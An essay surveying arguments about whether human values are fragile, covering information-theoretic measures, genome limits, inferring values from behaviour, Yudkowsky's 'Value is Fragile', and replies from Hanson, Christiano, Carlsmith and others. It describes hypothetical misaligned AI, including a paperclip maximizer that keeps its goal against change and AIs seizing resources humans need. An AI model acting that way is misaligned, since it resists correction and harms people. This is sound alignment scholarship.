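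### Optimization power

In a 2008 essay called *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky applied the same formula to an agent's choices. Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, and take the share that rank at least as high as the outcome *x* that the agent achieved. The agent's *optimization power* is

*−log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x)*

Optimization power is functional information with preference in place of function. Suppose Niel's assistant is looking for a bike in Oxford, where 1,024 are for sale. If she finds him the best one, her search has an optimization power of 10 bits. If she finds the fourth best, it has 8 bits, and if she picks one at random, it has about 1.4 bits on average.

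These numbers depend on whose preferences we use to rank the bikes. Suppose a program uses low price as a proxy for what Niel wants and returns the £5 wreck. It scores 10 bits if the bikes are ranked by price. If Niel thinks that only 20 of the 1,024 bikes are worse than the wreck, the same search scores about 0.03 bits by his ranking.

Optimization power depends only on the ranking of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another or how much effort the search took.

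### Information and fragility

None of these numbers measures fragility. Functional information comes closest, but two machines with the same functional information can differ in how easily they break. For example, a machine with 20 on-off switches might work whenever the first ten are off, regardless of the other ten. Of its 1,048,576 possible settings, 1,024 work, so its functional information is 10 bits. Starting from a working setting, flipping any of the last ten switches does no harm. A second machine with 20 switches might work only when the last ten repeat the pattern of the first ten. It also has 1,024 working settings and 10 bits of functional information, but flipping any single switch breaks it.

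A 20-switch machine with 1,024 working settings can provably tolerate at most ten of the 20 flips on average. Functional information therefore limits how robust a design can be, but a design within that limit can still be as brittle as the second machine. Its robustness depends on whether the working settings are next to one another, which can't be determined from their number alone.

Description length isn't a reliable measure of fragility either. A random password that guards nothing has a long description but isn't fragile, and the door code 0000 is fragile despite its short description. Extra length can even make a specification less fragile. If a door lock requires a four-digit code to be entered three times and uses the majority digit at each position, the user has to enter twelve digits, but the door still opens if any one of them is wrong.

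Conditional description length measures how much one specification differs from another. By this measure, every value system is fragile, including simple ones. Given a complete account of what somebody values, the instruction "multiply everything by minus one" takes only a few bits, and an AI system that followed it would aim for the worst outcomes that person could imagine. This result is too trivial to help either side much, although a programmer can reverse a sign by accident.

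Optimization power also doesn't measure how much value is lost. A search that returns the second-best of 1,024 outcomes instead of the best loses one bit, whether the two are almost equally good or the second is worthless.

### What the genome can hold

Nobody can calculate the description length of human values, but the size of the genome limits the part that people can inherit through their DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possibilities, which take 2 bits to encode, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

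Much of this DNA seems to do little. Natural selection tends to remove changes from the parts that matter, so geneticists can estimate the size of those parts by comparing species and looking for DNA that has changed unusually slowly. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is under such selection. In 2023, the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and put the share at 10.7% or more. These figures give about 510 million and 660 million bits, or 64 and 83 megabytes. The true amount of information is probably lower, because selection often tolerates more than one letter at a position. Most of this information concerns building and running a body, so only a fraction can concern what people want.

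The amount of information needed to specify a design or value system is a conditional description length, which means it depends on what reads the description. A genome specifies a person only in combination with a cell that can read it, just as a program specifies its output only in combination with a computer that runs the right language.

The limit does not apply to what people learn. Suppose a child hears 10,000 words a day until she is 18, or about 66 million words. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter. At six characters a word, including the space, she hears about 400 million bits, nearly as much information as the selected part of her genome holds. She forgets most of it, and most of it has nothing to do with values. But people learn much of what they care about this way, such as a religion, a football club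 or a particular idea of fairness, and sequencing their DNA would not reveal it.

The genome's modest size is weak evidence that values must be fairly simple, though some people cite it as such. A 100,000-word book of moral philosophy contains about 600,000 bits, counted the same way, so values that took up just 1% of the selected DNA would still fill about eight such books.

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 essay by Turner, gives a stronger reason to think that the inherited part is small. It argues that genes cannot directly encode a concern for most of the things people value. To fear death or love honesty, a person needs some concept of death or honesty. Brains learn such concepts from experience and store them in connections between neurons that differ from one person to the next. The genome is complete before learning starts, so it can't specify where in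 a particular brain a concept will be stored. It can specify taste receptors, reflexes, some simple reward signals and the general way in which the brain learns. On this view, human values develop from these features together with experience.

The usual reply is that a gene doesn't need the address if it can supply a crude pointer. A newly hatched chick tends to approach objects that have something like a head and neck, and then learns what its own mother looks like. The chick's genes provide a rough detector, which makes it likely that the chick becomes attached to a hen and not to a bucket, and experience provides the detailed concept. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, has proposed that much human motivation works similarly. Turner's argument allows for innate reflexes and reward signals, so the remaining disagreement is about which concepts such pointers can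 pick out. A crude detector for injustice, for example, is much harder to imagine than one for faces.

If Turner is right, the part of human values that comes from the genome may be quite short, but someone who copied only that part would not get human values. They would also need to copy the experience, or something with the same effect.

### Complex values and simple outcomes

Even if a full description of human values is very long, an AI system might not need all of it to produce a future that people would value highly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, made this point in his 2010 essay *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. He accepted that human values are complex, but objected to the assumption that an agent with complex values must want a complex future.

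He imagined an alien that has all the values of an ordinary human being, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. As long as it can't do that, it behaves much like anyone else. Once it has a superintelligent AI to carry out its wishes, the universe becomes very simple, although the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

Dai thought that people might resemble the alien more than they realise. Many of the things they want do not scale. There may be a limit to how much friendship or good food a person can use, and a single planet might well provide it. If people still want more of only a few things when a whole galaxy is available, those few values would determine what most of the future looks like.

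Suppose someone's values have a hundred parts, and that 99 of them can each contribute at most one unit of value, while the last contributes one unit for every star system devoted to it. With a billion star systems available, the last part accounts for 99.99999% of the achievable value, so an AI that knew nothing of the other 99 parts would still achieve nearly all of it.

The example depends on the values being added together. Dai noted that if a value that doesn't scale is instead multiplied by one that does, the AI needs to know about both. He was also unsure whether human values have this additive structure. His essay shows that inferring complex futures from complex values requires an argument, and it describes how a small share of the information might secure most of the value. People would still have to find out which share that is.

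### Reading values from behaviour

People make mistakes, so an observer who infers their values from their behaviour has to work out both what they want and how well they go about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

A person can be modelled as a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. If a colleague offers Ann a biscuit or an apple every afternoon and she always takes the biscuit, at least four explanations fit her behaviour.

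| Ann's planner | Reward for the biscuit | Reward for the apple | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Biscuit |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Biscuit |
| Takes the biscuit regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Biscuit |
| Can't resist sugar | 0 | 1 | Biscuit |

Her friends might favour the last explanation, according to which she would be better off with the apple. But watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all four correctly predict what she does every afternoon. Watching her in other situations won't help either, because a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ann does in each situation, and 0 to everything else, makes her whole life look perfectly rational. Anything she says about her weakness for sugar is also behaviour, so this reward function fits it too.

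When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the description length of each pair of planner and reward function. They gave the observer the advantage of already knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Any pair of planner and rewards that fits Ann's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. One such pair consists of that behaviour plus the rule "she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and she picks the highest reward". The rule adds only a few instructions, so this pair is close to the shortest possible. The same is true of the pair in which she always picks the lowest reward and the pair in which reward plays no part. Reversing every reward in the true pair, and having the planner treat each reward as its opposite, also takes only a few instructions and leaves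 her behaviour unchanged. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't tell whether Ann loves the things she pursues or hates them.

These results hold for any language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the silly ones. One reason is that a full account of someone's biases must include how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not distinguish the true pair from its mirror image.

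A wrong guess about the reward function could lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent that knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

But the missing information can be as little as one bit, which is enough to choose between Ann's true reward function and its mirror image. That bit has to come from an assumption about people, perhaps that they usually get some of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they infer that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Their theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any such assumptions, but they hope that a few minimal ones, plus enough data, will be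 sufficient.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Another way to transfer values is for people and AI systems to discuss them until they agree. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to calculate how much discussion this would take. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) sets out the basic model, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a later set of bounds.

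In the model, *N* agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about *M* objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different information and different beliefs about which state they are in, and they send messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by no more than *ε*. Nayebi's most general result is that in the worst case they have to exchange at least

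*constant × M × N² × log(1/ε)*

bits, whatever method they use. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and honest, have unlimited computing power and never mishear a message. Nayebi reasons that agreement can only be harder for real people and real machines.

The general bound can be modest. Ignoring the constant, three agents who want to agree to within 0.01 need about 600 bits for ten objectives and 60,000 bits for a thousand, which is about as much information as 10,000 words of English contain. The bound is also a worst case. Some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but people who begin with similar beliefs, or whose objectives mostly follow from a few principles, might need much less. The factor *N²* is also somewhat doubtful, because the proof adds up the communication needed by every pair of agents, even though a single message can inform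 several agents at once.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". Under the general bound, this is true only if there are enormously many separate objectives, as there would be if people needed one for each state of the world. A world with just 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. But no human brain could hold 10³⁰ unrelated opinions, so people's values must be far more compressed.

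With stricter assumptions about the conversation, the number of states matters even when there are few objectives. Suppose that each bit of a message can change the relevant likelihoods only by a limited factor, and that the agents first use a particular procedure to arrive at a common set of starting beliefs. The bound then becomes

*constant × M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))*

where *D* is the number of states and *ν* is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. If *D* is 10³⁰, agreement is out of reach unless the agents' beliefs are extremely close to begin with. Whether real conversations obey these rules is less clear. A person can change somebody's mind about a vast number of situations at once by stating a general principle.

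Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by drawing samples. In one example, two such agents have the same starting beliefs and a single objective, and they only have to agree to within 0.5. For one method, the upper bound on the number of computing steps they would need is larger than the number of atoms in the universe, though this does not show that every method would take as long. Rare events cause a more basic difficulty. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they will typically need about a million samples to notice.

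Nayebi therefore recommends that people agree on a short list of objectives and focus testing on the situations where errors would be most dangerous. A short list is easier to agree on, but whether it is good enough depends on how much people would lose if an AI system ignored everything left off it.

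## The argument that human value is fragile

Yudkowsky thinks that people could lose nearly everything if a powerful AI ignored a single item on the list of what they value. He made the case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). According to the essay, the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. They must also inherit what he calls metamorals, which seem to be the standards people use when they revise their morals. He did not defend this claim in full, because he thought a defence would draw on three-quarters of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He gave the conclusion, some examples and a few replies. The underlying argument seems to be this:

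1. Human values are accidents of the way the human species evolved.
2. Other minds, including artificial ones, need not share them.
3. What the future contains depends on the goals that steer it.
4. Several parts of human value are indispensable, so that a future without any one of them is nearly worthless even if it has all the rest.
5. So a future whose guiding goals do not inherit human values in detail will be nearly worthless.

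Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children. It gave them appetites and emotions that usually led to more surviving children, rather than a desire to maximize the number. People now pursue what these appetites and emotions make them want for its own sake. They enjoy sex when they use contraception, and they want new experiences even when they have nothing useful left to learn. If humans had evolved differently, they would have wanted different things.

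The usual example of a mind that doesn't share human values is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. It would judge a change to this aim the way it judges everything else, by how many paperclips would result, and giving up on paperclips results in fewer of them. It would therefore keep the aim, contrary to the common objection that an intelligent machine would notice how silly the aim is and change it. Yudkowsky adds that valuable things appear only because something that values them acts to bring them about.

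The conclusion also requires that goals from other sources will usually lack something indispensable. Suppose three things are indispensable, and the chances of getting each are independent. An unrelated mind with a 1% chance of valuing each will value all three one time in a million. A copy of human values with a 1% chance of missing each will have all three about 97% of the time. So the argument is much stronger against unrelated minds than against imperfect copies of human values.

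Yudkowsky expected some readers to call him parochial. He replied that he would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, and that the future will look like this if things go right. But the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value that only some humans hold, and a paperclip maximizer would not value that variety.

### Three things to leave out

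Yudkowsky's first example is a more extreme version of MIRI's species that rarely gets bored. It is a mind that has almost all of human morality but no boredom, so it replays the best experience it can find until the end of time. He finds this future worthless, but that depends on how much a repeat is worth. Suppose the first playing is worth 1. If each repeat is worth 10% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 10. If every repeat is worth as much as the first, a trillion playings are worth a trillion, and the future is extremely good. Carlsmith reports that various friends of his would accept endlessly repeated bliss, though he admits that his social circle is unusual.

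The next mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar case famous in 1974 with his "experience machine", which gives anyone who plugs in whatever experiences they like. The feelings are all present, so an AI that checked its work by asking people how they felt would never find the error.

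This example depends on boredom more than it seems to. Yudkowsky calls the resulting future boring and repetitive because the mind's sense of novelty is false. That objection would not apply to a machine that supplied truly varied experiences, where the only loss would be contact with reality. Many people would consider that a serious loss, but it is harder to believe that it would remove nearly all the future's value.

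Finally, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody enjoys them. If the other goods are worth something only when someone experiences them, then leaving out consciousness makes the total value zero, as multiplying by zero would. This is the most convincing of the three examples, but Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible. Perhaps anything that can do science is conscious. A mind that never gets bored, by contrast, is easy to imagine, but people disagree about how bad its future would be.

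Yudkowsky accepts that only some omissions are fatal. In another essay from the same month, he gave a rough idea of which ones, naming sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. He wrote that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future, but that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these three. He also thought that evolved aliens were unlikely to have a sense of humour, so a future without jokes could presumably still be good.

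This fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's demand for detailed inheritance, since aliens who evolved separately would inherit nothing from humans. He can reply that "boredom" is a short word for something complicated, which the aliens would have to match quite closely. But then the requirement is a close match in a few respects, and inheritance from humans is only the most likely way to meet it.

### The 2025 version

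Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The economist Robin Hanson, who used to blog alongside Yudkowsky, quotes several of its key sentences in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most alien species would probably not choose a civilization in which every home contains a large prime number of stones. Similarly, they argue, most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people, because flourishing people are not the most efficient means to an AI's strange, alien purposes.

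The 2025 book predicts that AI developers will end up with a mind "almost absolutely different" from anything that humans evolved or developed through culture. That would be a large difference in values, so the prediction doesn't depend on fragility. Yudkowsky's 2009 argument, by contrast, imagined an almost human mind with one thing removed. Showing that value survives small errors would therefore refute the 2009 argument but not the book's. If someone showed that training gives AI systems roughly human values, that would undermine the book's argument, and it would then matter a great deal whether roughly human values are good enough.

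The book's online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, answers the charge of parochialism again. It argues that most possible minds don't want a diverse universe, and that such a superintelligence would probably take the resources that other civilizations need. People who like the idea of a strange and varied future therefore can't hand control to just any mind. The supplement compares this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everything may be taken over by the intolerant.

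### Whether other minds would get bored

Boredom is useful, so perhaps other minds would have it too. An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will never find a better one. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to try new things. If natural selection gave humans boredom for this reason, it might give aliens boredom too, and an AI might deliberately adopt something similar.

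Yudkowsky replies that this reason runs out. Suppose an agent will make paperclips *N* times. The yield of an untried method is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent can always go back to a method it has tried. If it tries *m* methods once each and then sticks with the best, its expected total is

*m/2 + (N − m) × m/(m + 1)*

This is highest when *m* is about √(2*N*). With a million rounds, the agent should try about 1,400 methods, which takes 0.14% of its time. With a trillion rounds, it should try about 1.4 million, which takes 0.00014%. It spends the rest of its time repeating one method, so the longer the future lasts, the smaller the share of it that contains anything new.

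People want a steady supply of novelty even when it has stopped being useful, but only in some activities. Yudkowsky points out that they don't tire of breathing or of caring about other people. They do tire of things in between, such as playing the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly. Aliens who were satisfied by slightly different colours would, by human standards, spend most of their time doing the same thing. Aliens who tired of things much faster than humans do would seem chaotic, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it. So even if many aliens get bored, the human kind of boredom may be uncommon among them.

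Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had accurately described the human desire for novelty. He noted that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that those who want a new car every year may want it for status rather than to learn anything. But a career that looks monotonous to outsiders may be full of new problems, and few of these people would watch the same film every night. Hanson's examples suggest that people differ in how much novelty they want, which matters to whether one person's ideal future would suit another.

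Another objection, from one of Yudkowsky's readers, was that the best method never changes in the paperclip example, but an agent whose rivals keep inventing things has to keep learning or lose. The reader thought that animals with long lives and changing surroundings, such as parrots, dogs and humans, get bored, while spiders and sea urchins don't. He inferred that boredom would persist as long as competition did. His evidence was thin, because he judged whether an animal gets bored mostly by how much it moves. But he was right that Yudkowsky's reply works best for a single AI with no competitors.

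Competition would make agents explore, but it wouldn't make them value novelty for its own sake. A company run by AI systems might do research forever to stay ahead of its rivals and use every discovery to build more identical factories. Yudkowsky thought something like human boredom might recur, and rated the chance as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximizer.

### From "not optimized for" to "worthless"

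Turner found a gap later in the argument. If nothing with human-like goals steers the future, it will not be optimized for human values, because no course of action serves every goal equally well when choices matter. But a future that isn't optimized for human values is not necessarily worthless. The Alps, for example, are wonderful to hike in even though nobody designed them for hikers.

Turner suggested how Yudkowsky might fill this gap. Even a decent future by human standards uses resources, such as matter and energy, that could serve other goals. Most goals are best served by using those resources in ways that do nothing for people. A mining company that wanted every tonne of rock in the Alps would leave no mountains to hike on, even if it had nothing against hikers.

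The repaired argument depends on what the goals are like and who can oppose them. A company that wanted only a thousand tonnes of rock would leave nearly all of the Alps alone, as would a greedier one that had to respect other people's property. An AI might also produce something valuable by accident, for example if it wanted to build a certain kind of machine and those machines turned out to be conscious and enjoy themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this would probably produce little value, because nobody would be optimizing for valuable experiences.

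Turner's step also doesn't show that the resulting future would be neutral. Some of Christiano's readers worried that an AI indifferent to suffering might create workers that suffer, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Such a future could be much worse than an empty one.

### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether robots obey the same laws as humans. Someone who had to move to another country would look for people they knew and liked, affordable goods, and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose by how the locals answer surveys about their values. He thought that if robots mostly get what they want by trading, what they want shouldn't matter much to humans.

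Hanson applied this even to robots far more capable than people. Humans would be like retirees who have no skills to sell but still own property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, humans could live comfortably and watch whatever weird world the robots created.

Hanson preferred the same approach to values that change over generations. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems built by them, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answered that older generations could instead pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. He thought this would be easier and safer, and that it had worked many times before.

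One reader asked Hanson what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that the law would have to keep power from concentrating. Another pointed out that if engineers can make robots want to obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines when Hanson's proposal could work. Law protects the weak because most of the powerful members of society commit themselves to siding with the victim. Robots could therefore have two reasons not to rob humans, even if they didn't care about them. A robot that wanted to rob humans would need to recruit a majority, measured by power, and the others might punish it for trying. Even robots that expected to gain from the robbery would have some reason to refuse, because they might belong to the next minority to be robbed.

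This protection fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together. It is also weaker if there is an obvious line between humans and robots, because everyone could then guess who would side with whom, and the robots could treat robbing humans as a special case that threatened no one else. The essay therefore suggests that humans would be safer among a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws. It also acknowledges that compassion may help keep law stable today, and that robots might lack it.

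If Hanson is right, humans could have a good future even though the goals that steer most of the universe are alien to them. But this is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky fears. Suppose humans end up owning one star in a billion in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. They would have a hundred star systems, a huge gain over what they have now, but the rest of the galaxy would go to purposes they might not care about at all. Almost all of what humans could have done with the whole galaxy would be lost. Hanson's argument is more persuasive if the comparison that matters is with what humans have now, and if no AI becomes strong enough to ignore the law.

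### Unaligned AI that might still be worth having

In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which AIs people should be willing to hand the universe to despite having different preferences from them. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one whose preferences match people's own. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed his post.

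Christiano warned against confusing whether a conscious AI deserves kind treatment with whether people should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Many people think of future AIs as humanity's children, who will spread through space making some strange new kind of art. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximizing something like profit.

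Still, he thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His example was a civilization that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth. He called this an implausible way to build AI, but the example makes the moral question clearer. These beings would come from the same sort of process that produced humans, and he doubted that details such as whether their planet was 10% smaller would matter much. He was also moved by the golden rule, since we would want them to give us a chance if our situations were reversed.

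Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one. He added that more thought could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. Even if an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor, he recommended building an aligned one, because people could then take their time to decide.

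One of his readers replied that we would be happy to hand the universe to the simulated civilization only because we expect it to share our values on some level. If so, the example is about an AI that is aligned by luck. That seems right, but the example still counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion as he worded it. The simulated people would inherit nothing from human morals, but having a history similar to ours might be enough to make their future valuable.

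*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay, questions whether unaligned AIs would have random or alien preferences. It suggests that many people expect such AIs to have little moral value because they picture a paperclip maximizer, and cites a Twitter poll as support. Such a poll can show what people picture, but not whether they are wrong. A critic who replied to the essay conceded that his own considerations didn't make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable. Both sides rely mostly on guesses about AIs that don't exist yet.

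### Whether other people's values are fatal too

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) explores the problem that the arguments for fragility also count against other people's values. Yudkowsky doesn't trust the universe, or intelligence as such, to produce a good future, but he trusts human hearts to some extent. The "deeper atheist" of the title trusts only their own heart.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. In Yudkowsky's examples, either outcome would destroy nearly all value, so if these friends still held their views after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to consider them little better than paperclip maximizers. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups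 have similar genes and habits of thought, and many of their members read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines all follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond, while the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, far away in the other direction. Moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but disagree wildly about what to do with a galaxy.

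He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. He finds the conclusion that other people are as bad as paperclip maximizers absurd, and he takes that as a reason to examine the assumptions behind it, including that a single agent will optimize everything without restraint. If differences between people's values turn out not to be fatal, that is some evidence that an AI whose values differed by a similar amount would not be fatal either.

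Yudkowsky has a biological reason to treat people differently from AI. Since at least 2008, he has used a 1990 argument by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that sexual reproduction forces complex adaptations to be nearly the same throughout a species. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes and does nothing if any of them is missing. If half the population has each gene, independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. If 99% of the population has each gene, about 90% of people have all ten.

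A gene that helps only in combination with nine others gives its carriers hardly any advantage while the others are rare. Natural selection can therefore build a complex adaptation only step by step, with each gene becoming common before the next one that depends on it can spread. By the time the adaptation is complete, nearly everyone has nearly all the genes for it. This is mostly true even of the differences between men and women, because both sexes carry most of the genes for both kinds of body, and a few genes determine which kind develops. If sympathy and boredom are complex adaptations, almost every human being has them, but nothing comparable guarantees that an AI will.

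This argument allows for large differences between people. It doesn't rule out variation in simple quantities, such as height or how quickly people get bored, and it covers only what people inherit. If Turner is right that genes supply mostly reflexes, reward signals and a way of learning, then people can acquire quite different values even though they learn them in the same way. For example, Carlsmith's friends presumably get bored like everyone else, but they don't consider boredom important when they think about the ideal future.

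Shared adaptations can even set people against each other. Carlsmith gives the example of two egoists, Bob and Sally, who each want the same good things for themselves. Their brains may work in identical ways, but each would be disappointed by a universe arranged for the other.

The recombination argument helps Yudkowsky most if value is fragile only to the loss of whole parts. In that case, people can generally trust one another, since they all have the parts, and should fear an AI that lacks one. But Yudkowsky has sometimes made a stronger claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if somebody had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. If small changes are fatal, Tooby and Cosmides give people little reason to trust one another, because people do differ in small ways. If they aren't, an AI that had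 every part of human value in slightly wrong proportions might do about as well as another person would. Anyone who would trust their neighbour with a galaxy but not this AI needs another reason, perhaps that its proportions are likely to be much further off than any neighbour's.

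## How the parts of value combine

An AI that had every part of human value in slightly wrong proportions could be almost harmless or almost useless, depending on how the parts combine. Suppose people care about ten features of the future, such as happiness, freedom and knowledge, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. In one future every feature scores 0.9, and in another nine features score 1 and the tenth scores 0. Both futures average 0.9, but other rules for combining the scores give very different results.

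| Rule | Every feature at 0.9 | Nine features at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores (a sum, rescaled) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product of the scores | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 if every feature reaches 0.8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if every feature reaches 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if at least nine features reach 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three are threshold rules, under which a future has either full value or none. They differ from one another as much as the sum differs from the product, so anyone who thinks value has a threshold still has to work out where it lies.

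If the parts of value combine as a product, leaving one out loses much more value than getting the proportions wrong. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources among ten parts of value, and the future is worth the product of the ten amounts. The AI does best by giving each part ten units. If it gives eleven units to five of the parts and nine to the other five, it gets 95% of the best possible value. If it gives one part nothing and divides everything evenly among the other nine, the product is zero.

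If value is the product of the amounts of its parts, then having more parts makes it more fragile. With the same 10% errors, a value system with 100 parts keeps about 61% of its value, and one with 1,000 parts keeps less than 1%. This changes if value is instead the *geometric mean* of the amounts, which for ten parts is the tenth root of the product. The 10% errors then reduce value by only half a percent however many parts there are, although a missing part still reduces it to zero. Both rules rank any two futures the same way, but they can rank gambles differently, such as whether to risk a good future for a chance of a better one.

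### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore made the classic case against valuing a whole by adding up the values of its parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considered the value of being conscious of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, if any. Consciousness alone doesn't seem to have much either, since people are conscious of many dull things. But Moore thought consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the two parts have separately. He called a whole *organic* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

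Moore distinguished a part of such a whole from a means to it. A brush is a means to a picture, so if a painter could produce the same picture without one, losing the brush would not reduce the value of the result. Consciousness of the picture is part of the whole, and what remains without it is no longer the thing that had great value, even though consciousness may have no value of its own. Someone who judged each item on a list of human values by its worth alone could therefore cross out consciousness and lose almost everything of value, much as in Yudkowsky's example of discoveries that nobody enjoys.

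Moore's principle is much broader than multiplication, though. He thought the value of a whole bears "no regular proportion" to the sum of the values of its parts, whereas multiplication is a regular rule. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives examples in which adding something bad improves the whole. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Moore also believed that punishing a wrongdoer can make the world less bad, even though it adds the evil of his suffering to the evil of his wickedness. The principle therefore allows a whole to keep its value, or even become better, when it loses a part.

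Philosophers who think the values of the parts simply add up have replies, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle. One claim is that a life of varied days is better than a life of identical days, even if every day is equally good. According to Heathwood, critics reply that variety is good only because it prevents boredom. If they are right, the mind Yudkowsky imagined, which never gets bored, loses much less by repeating its best experience than he thought.

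Another reply is to add up larger parts. Pleasure seems good and suffering bad, so adding their values implies that when somebody suffers, the situation is better if somebody else enjoys watching. To avoid this, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that bare pleasure has any value. He held that only pleasure *in* some particular thing does, and that pleasure in another person's pain can be bad. Philosophers who accept this can still add up values, but it doesn't make value more robust. If the smallest thing with any value is a person enjoying a real discovery, then removing either the enjoyment or the reality removes all of that value. The values of different lives might add up while the ingredients of each life multiply, and an AI that mistakenly left the same ingredient out of every life would then lose all the value.

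### A pleasant world with one flaw

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the idea of a product to the value of the whole future. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They measure futures against the *best feasible future*, the one humanity would reach if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they could go. It scores 1 and extinction scores 0. They use gambles to place other futures on this scale. A future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores above 0.9.

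Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a world where everyone has plenty and gets most of what they want could still lose much of its value because of a flaw its inhabitants might never notice, even though many people would presumably score this utopia close to 1.

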